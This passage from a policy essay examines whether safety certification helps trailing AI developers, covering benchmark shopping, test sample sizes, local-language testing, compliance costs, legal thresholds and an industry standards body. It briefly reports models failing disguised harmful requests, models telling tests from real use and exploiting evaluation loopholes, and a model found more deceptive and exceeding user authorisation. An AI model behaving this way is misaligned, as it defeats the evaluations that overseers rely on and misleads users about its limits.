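Developers have good commercial reasons to seek a favourable result. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three incentives for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. Passing an easy test that buyers mistake for a hard one can improve a developer's reputation just as much, at less cost.

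Letting developers choose among tests makes this worse. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of passing any given test, an unsafe one has a 20% chance, and half of all applicants are safe. If the certifier assigns one test, about 82% of the models that pass are safe. If developers can instead take five tests and submit only the best result, nearly every safe model passes, but so do 67% of the unsafe ones. Only 60% of certified models are then safe, so the certificate adds little to what buyers already knew.

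The calculation assumes that a model's results on different tests are unrelated. In practice they are somewhat related, but the typical correlation between the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared was only 0.22. A developer whose model does poorly on one test therefore has a fair chance of finding another on which it does well.

Developers can also leave out subjects that might make their model look bad. Z.ai published strong coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyberattack skills, hijacking or safeguards. Results also depend on how hard the test is. *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but failed almost every time when testers disguised the requests.

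An outside certifier doesn't remove these incentives if the applicant pays and can go elsewhere, as the lax web seals showed. But sponsorship doesn't necessarily decide the result. Several AI companies helped design or sponsor the hijacking competition. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well in it, but models from Amazon and Meta, which also took part, were among the more vulnerable. The organisers hid the models' names from the attackers, which made it harder to favour any company.

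Foreign buyers may also suspect CAISI of favouring American models, but it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which is some evidence that it reports good results for Chinese models too.

### How to make the tests harder to game

Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability, so that readers can see whether it measures anything other than capability. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to state what a score measures, how they calculated it and which models they tested. They also recommend publishing each type of error separately, which would expose a program that calls everything unsafe. These steps take little effort, but they help only buyers who look at more than whether a model passed.

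Secret tests make it harder for developers to train on the questions. CAISI uses several, including a private software test on which GLM-5.2 performed significantly worse than an American model that GLM-5.2's developer had claimed it surpassed. But outsiders can't check whether a secret test is fair, which is a particular problem when the certifier is unknown abroad. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, because attackers soon find ways around defences that did well on older tests. Quarterly testing would suit fast-changing models, but a small developer would have to keep paying for it.

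The number of tests also limits how much a certificate can show. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests has 30 items. A model that refused all 30 might still comply with up to about 10% of similar requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 1% would require about 300 refusals in a row, and lowering it below 0.1% would require about 3,000. It is practical for certifiers to ask a model that many simple questions, but not to run that many long simulations of an agent at work.

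More testing does not help if the model behaves differently when it is being watched. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This may be a greater problem with frontier models than with weaker ones. If so, a trailing developer would have a modest advantage because its test results might be easier to believe, but this would need to be checked for the particular model.

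### Can local tests reveal real strengths?

Supporters of domestic developers can fairly reply to much of this that global benchmarks can miss what a developer knows about its own country, a point already raised in the Korean case. A hospital in Seoul or a bank in Mumbai needs a model that understands the local language, law and customs.

Some evidence suggests that frontier models have room to improve on safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested how well 15 models could apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. No model averaged above 3.08 for avoiding harm, although the best scored 4.41 for comprehension and 4.76 for tone. GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable model, scored 1.06 points higher than Kimi-K2.6 on capability but barely higher on avoiding harm. In this kind of work, a trailing developer may be much further behind on capability than on safety.

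Test results also vary with language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the Kimi series, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed the censorship in Chinese. A pass in one legal system may also not impress buyers in another, because a newspaper in Taipei could see censorship that satisfies a regulator in Beijing as a defect.

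Local-language tests can overstate the safety of weak models even more than English tests do. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that four small models had given to harmful requests and that an automated judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model had either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger models, real refusals were the most common answer in every language tested. A certifier who counted every harmless answer as a success would have mistaken the small models' poor language skills for safety.

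None of these studies shows a domestic developer beating the frontier developers on safety in its own language. To show that, an independent evaluator would need to write the test with local experts, run the frontier developers' current models under the same conditions, and separate refusals from misunderstood prompts. Kakao's Korean results don't meet that standard, because Kakao helped build the benchmark and the comparison was with small models.

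Tests of knowledge about a specific industry or legal system could be more promising, because experts can often agree on the right answers. Suppose a domestic model gets 95% of questions about Korean tenancy law right and the leading model gets 90%. A housing agency that answers 10,000 such questions a year would give 500 wrong answers with the domestic model and 1,000 with the leading one. The agency would have a strong reason to choose the domestic model, but it wouldn't be trading capability for safety, because the domestic model would be more capable at that job.

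## Do safety requirements cost trailing developers more than the leaders?

Even an accurate certificate helps only developers that can afford it. Advocates recommend certification to trailing developers, but if critics are right that safety requirements burden small firms most, it could widen the leaders' advantage.

### What a developer pays for

Staff, testing, outside audits and paperwork are the easiest costs to count. The table shows a hypothetical yearly budget for a small developer that releases two models a year. Only the testing figure comes from a published estimate, Wilson's $235,000 for a high-quality set of pre-release tests.

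| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads | $1,000,000 |
| Testing | Two releases at $235,000 each | $470,000 |
| Outside audit and certificates | One audit, plus a certificate for each model | $300,000 |
| Documentation | Technical writing and legal advice | $230,000 |
| Total | | $2,000,000 |

The same $2 million is a very different burden for firms of different sizes.

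| Yearly revenue | Share spent on safety requirements |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
| $200 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

In a single quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly as much as the firm in the last row. The cost could easily exceed the profit of the firm in the first row. That firm could raise its prices by 10% to compensate, but this would make its model harder to sell. In the earlier example of a buyer choosing between a leader's model and a certified weaker one, raising the weaker model's price from 40 to 44 would raise the loss above which the buyer prefers it from 500 to 600.

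This comparison exaggerates the difference, because some safety costs grow with sales. If *F* is the fixed cost, *R* is revenue and *v* is the share of revenue that goes on things like filters that check every answer, then

burden = *F*/*R* + *v*.

With *v* at 1%, the smallest firm spends 11% of its revenue on safety and the largest spends 1.01%. A frontier developer also has more dangerous capabilities to test, but even $200 million a year, 100 times as much as the small firm spends, would be only 1% of its $20 billion revenue.

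A leading developer can lose far more from a delayed release than it spends on testing. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

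Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the decision cost in lost sales. If a new model would have brought in an extra $500 million a month, each month of delay would cost 250 times the small developer's safety budget. Lost sales are roughly proportional to a company's size, so delay does not burden small firms disproportionately the way fixed costs do. But a leader can keep selling its previous model while it fixes the new one, whereas a start-up with one product and a year's cash would use up a quarter of that cash in a three-month delay.

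Safety training can also make a model less useful, and there is some evidence that the loss is greater for small models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained Anthropic models of several sizes to be helpful and avoid harm. The smaller models then did worse on a wide range of tests, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax", while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. These models are now very old, and developers have found ways to reduce the loss, so this is weak evidence about current models. Any such loss would matter most to developers of small models, such as Kakao.

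Comparing costs as a share of revenue is fair for a legal requirement but can mislead for a voluntary certificate. Suppose a $2 million certificate would win either firm a $10 million contract with a 50% profit margin. Each firm would gain $3 million after paying for the certificate. That is 15% of the small firm's revenue, so it has a much stronger reason than the large firm to get certified. If no such contract exists, the small firm can decline to buy the certificate.

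A trailing developer can't choose to skip certification if the law requires it or if buyers won't deal with anyone who lacks it. FedRAMP, whose security reviews can cost more than a million dollars, put small cloud vendors in this position in the American federal market. The objection that certification costs trailing developers more therefore gets stronger as more firms are certified.

### Estimates for the EU AI Act

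The best-known estimates of what the EU AI Act would cost companies date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission relied on the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), led by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. For a high-risk AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the development cost.

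A company also needs a quality-management system, a set of procedures for controlling its work. The study estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. This is the cost that hurts small firms. At the top of these ranges, a company with one high-risk product would pay about €416,000 in the first year. A company with 20 such products would pay about €35,000 per product, because it could spread the cost of the management system across them.

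*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) used these figures to attack the proposal. It was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes most such regulation, and estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. In its example, a business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 is roughly the cost of setting up a management system and maintaining it for a year, and the 40% loss corresponds to a profit margin of 10%.

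Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who had worked on the study, objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* that critics were treating a worst case as typical. The highest estimates applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and only to their high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Many companies already had a quality-management system for other reasons.

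This weakens the €31 billion estimate more than the small-business example. A young company that makes a single recruitment tool is more likely than a large one to have no management system, and its only product is high-risk. Voluntary certification could help it, since a company that already holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification has set up some of the procedures the Act requires.

All these figures were forecasts. They predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they apply more to small companies that build products on language models than to the companies that train them.

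### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, offers evidence of how a broad regulation affected small technology firms. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

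A website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had a reason to keep the vendors it knew. A hospital or bank that becomes liable for its AI system might likewise choose a well-known frontier developer. That would be a problem for advocates of certification, who expect cautious buyers to be the trailing developer's best customers.

However, the increase in concentration across all vendors combined had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Small vendors also had no official way to prove that they complied. The GDPR provides for certificates, but European regulators did not approve the first EU-wide seal until October 2022. The study therefore shows how cautious buyers behave when small sellers have no recognised proof of compliance, a problem that certification should solve.

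The effect on mobile apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left may have had few users. The fall in launches matters more. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches probably prevents some successes too.

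*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) uses company accounts to estimate that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed companies by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology companies did worse than average, while the largest ones were barely affected.

Together, the studies make it plausible that a broad law can cost small technology firms more than large ones, but they don't show that AI safety rules will do so. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many apps and advertising vendors relied on for their income. Google and Facebook depend less on getting data from others because they collect so much from their own users. Requiring tests before release doesn't deprive developers of any comparable input. The GDPR also covers nearly everyone, whereas the main laws on frontier AI exempt most small developers.

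### Who is exempt

Whether these laws cover a developer usually depends on how much computing it used to train its model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Some laws also have a revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, gives the thresholds in the California, New York and EU rules below.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Examples of those duties |
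|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The same kinds of duty, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, basic tier for general-purpose models | At least 10²³ operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy |
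| EU AI Act, upper tier | At least 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | At least 10²⁶ operations | Manage risks over the system's life |

California also puts some lighter duties on developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue one. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Early versions of the RAISE Act and a draft of SB 53 included outside checks, but CSIS reports that legislators removed them after industry opposition.

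Few trailing developers reach these thresholds. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. KT's certified Korean model, Mideum K 2.5 Pro, has 32 billion parameters. If KT trained it on 20 trillion tokens (a hypothetical figure), it used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the EU's upper threshold and about 4% of Korea's. By contrast, a model with only 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10²³ operations, enough to put it in the EU's basic tier if its developer offered it there. The duties in that tier are fairly light, and the EU waives the documentation for most open-source models.

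According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations by May 2026, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low, because developers rarely publish these figures. Still, the EU's upper tier clearly extends to smaller models than the American laws do.

A revenue threshold addresses the fixed-cost objection more directly. For a developer that just meets California's $500 million threshold, a $2 million cost is 0.4% of revenue, and even a $10 million cost would be 2%. California's legislators also considered trailing developers specifically. CSIS quotes an abandoned clause of SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers "significantly behind the frontier" might create a substantial risk of catastrophe. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required new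 legislation.

South Korea's threshold will matter more if its industrial policy succeeds. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is a small part of the government's 4.7 trillion won frontier programme. A Korean developer that trained such a model would take on the safety duties as it narrowed the gap with the leaders.

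Exemptions reduce trailing developers' costs by leaving their safety unexamined, and they too have critics. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a 2025 report from the American think tank that runs the Center for Data Innovation, argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk. It recommends dropping Korea's threshold and having the AI Safety Institute test systems in use instead. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he said that focusing on the largest models could give people false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

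Thresholds based on computing power also don't help small companies whose products count as high-risk because of how customers use them. The EU AI Act makes some concessions to these companies, including simpler documentation, lower assessment fees and lower maximum fines, but they still have to comply. In Korea, the duties for "high-impact" AI also depend on use. ITIF calls these duties "process-heavy" and wants to replace them with measurable performance targets. It also opposes the Korean law's rule that small and medium-sized firms get priority for government support, because it thinks Korea needs larger firms to compete globally.

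An exemption from safety requirements helps a trailing developer less if it wants to compete on safety. The developer needs evidence to show its customers, so it has to pay for tests and an audit whether or not the law requires them. The exemption mainly benefits its domestic rivals that compete on price, because they can skip the expense.

The exemptions could also change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's first important decisions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled further proposals in November, including independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns.

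Three serious bills are also before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer above the thresholds could still have to satisfy several regulators. Overlapping rules would add to the risk, seen in Tsoy's model, that strict regulation drives a provider out of the market.

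### How a standard can raise rivals' costs

The largest firms often help write safety requirements, and a firm can profit even from a rule that costs it money. The classic account of this is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983).

Salop and Scheffman contrast this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals close and then hopes to recover the money. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first or drive them out of the market. It can charge more or sell more as soon as their costs rise. Salop and Scheffman point out that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at no cost to the firm that wanted it.

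Suppose a leader has 2 million customers who each pay $10,000 a year, and several small rivals have 2,000 customers each at the same price. The revenues are those in the first and last rows of the earlier table. A new standard costs every firm $2 million a year, which is $1 per customer for the leader and $1,000 per customer for each rival. The rivals raise their price to $11,000 to cover it. If the leader can now raise its own price by just $10 without losing customers, it collects an extra $20 million and spends $2 million, so it gains $18 million from a rule that made the whole industry pay. In general, the leader profits if

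rise in its price > rise in its own cost per customer,

as long as its sales hold up.

A safety standard can cost trailing developers more than the leaders even if everyone who wrote it wanted safer AI, and it may still be worth having if it prevents serious harm. It is fairer to judge a standard by whether it costs small developers more than safety requires. Requiring every developer to run its own computing cluster for tests would probably do so if small developers could share one.

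The theory also holds only if the rule applies to the rivals. If California regulates OpenAI but exempts a small developer, the law raises OpenAI's costs and helps the small developer a little. According to CSIS, Anthropic's proposal for legislation applies only to the largest systems and developers. A company that mainly wanted to raise small competitors' costs would propose a rule that covered them.

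### The leaders' own standards body

Critics most often make this charge about a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning together. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published the proposal for it in July 2026. Under the plan described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. The body would be patterned on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a government agency's supervision.

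OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's provisional name.

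Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, is the fullest public account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The planners have not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself, a job that the US government's CAISI already does in part.

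The first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open-source models. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so these developers could come under its standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who might have little say in writing the standards.

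Leaving small developers out of the scheme spares them the cost but could shut them out of a market. If banks or public agencies began asking for an audit by an accredited auditor, a developer outside the scheme might not be able to get one. Accreditation could also raise prices. Few people can test frontier models competently, and if the leaders hire most of them, a small developer will have to pay more for the rest or wait. Salop and Scheffman's argument applies here because audits are an input that both the leader and its rivals must buy.

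Whether trailing developers would bear a heavier burden depends largely on how members shared the body's cost. Hassabis expects the money to come mostly from industry, because the body must attract excellent technical staff and pay for a lot of computing. Suppose the body costs $100 million a year and has ten members with combined annual revenue of $200 billion. Equal fees would be $10 million each, half the revenue of a member earning $20 million. If members paid in proportion to revenue, that member would owe $10,000.

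#### The critics

The most direct attack comes from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a trailing Canadian AI developer. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls the leaders' plan a cartel. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant American companies deciding what they should be. Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells AI systems to banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries. Certification should help a trailing developer win cautious customers like these.

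Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission named three agencies whose ratings counted for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, and published no criteria for others to qualify. The agencies also collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Cohere notes that there were still only three such agencies 25 years later, and that they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

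The commission also recognised a few other agencies along the way, but mergers removed them. The history still supports Gomez's concern about entry. Congress opened the system to new agencies in 2006, yet the original three still issue well over 90% of ratings. Once buyers are used to a few names, published criteria may come too late to help anyone else.

Gomez also cites the competition-law exemption that European carmakers obtained in 1985. They had argued that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them. AI companies could make a similar argument for controlling who tests their models.

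In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the data company Databricks, worries more broadly that a few private companies are using safety to decide who can work at the frontier and what research they can do. Stokel-Walker questions the motives of the big American labs, which are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their sales. A commercial motive is a good reason to have someone other than the labs check the rules that follow from these warnings, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

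Some large companies also oppose safety rules, and part of that opposition is about protecting their own freedom rather than small companies' survival. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that competition and liability already give AI companies reason to build safely, according to TechCentral's *Meta to the AI industry* (2026). According to Li, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to stall an earlier White House plan for a public-private regulator. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so it stands to lose from anything that slows the industry.

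In South Korea, some people have concluded that safety cannot make up for a lack of capability. Kim Dong-won reported in September that companies and countries with frontier models increasingly decided how to test AI. Kim Myung-joo said that Korea needs frontier technology and evaluation skills to take part in international decisions, not just to become a trusted evaluator. A developer that plans to compete on certified safety needs a respected standard, and the competitors it hopes to beat may write that standard.

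#### The labs' answer

OpenAI's fullest reply came before the report of a body without government oversight. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that democratic governments should make the critical decisions on frontier safety, "not solely" the frontier labs. Lehane supports independent audits, incident reports and security standards for the companies with the most capable systems, so the main costs would fall on OpenAI and its closest competitors.

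Lehane also uses the cost objection to argue for a single national standard, saying that different rules in each state would take resources away from safety work, especially at start-ups and small companies. He is right that separate rules could be expensive for a small company. If five states each required a separate report costing $200,000, a firm earning $20 million would spend 5% of its revenue on them, compared with 1% if all five accepted the same report. But the existing state laws exempt a firm of that size, so for now a single standard would mostly save money for companies like OpenAI.

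The labs can also say that they asked for public oversight. Stan reports that they first planned a body under federal supervision, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. According to Li, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. On this account, the labs are filling a gap that the government left, but that doesn't give small developers a reason to trust the result.

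#### Ways to make the standards fairer

Several outside proposals would keep the leaders' money and expertise while limiting their control. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy want to separate defining "safe" from testing for it. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, open to every evaluator, but not for writing the standards. Shared tools would help trailing developers in particular, because the industry would split a cost that each firm now bears alone.

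The article raises concerns about using FINRA as a model. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, but critics worry that the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may also hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body. If so, a Korean or European certificate could keep some value at home even after the leading developers have their own.

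Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer to share the work of setting standards, as long as governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the results. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more comfortable with private standards. They defend voluntary standards developed through an open process with many kinds of participant, as a second-best answer where ideal regulation is out of reach. An open process would meet Cohere's objection about who takes part, but it would still somewhat favour large companies because they can afford to send staff to years of meetings.

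### When the leaders have auditors too

The leaders' own body may take months to start, but outside audits are closer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary plan that leading American developers signed with the White House in September, now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

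Only the companies that signed the Accord have to pay its costs, so it does not directly raise costs for trailing developers. The signatories can easily afford them, since even a $20 million audit would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion. On cost alone, the Accord slightly favours firms that did not sign.

Certification's effect on sales could be much worse for trailing developers than for the leaders. Once OpenAI and Google can show a bank an outside auditor's report, a Korean or European certificate no longer sets its holder apart. If the certificate becomes a condition of entry, the trailing developer will pay a larger share of its revenue than the leaders do just to compete.

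How soon this happens depends on what the auditors examine. A developer with a rigorous product certificate could still offer something extra if the auditors check only internal controls, but will have much less room to do so if they test the models themselves. The six companies only have to hire auditors by the end of December, and the first findings will take longer. KT, which certified its model in July 2026, may therefore have about a year when it can show Korean customers an independent certificate for a particular model and the leaders cannot.
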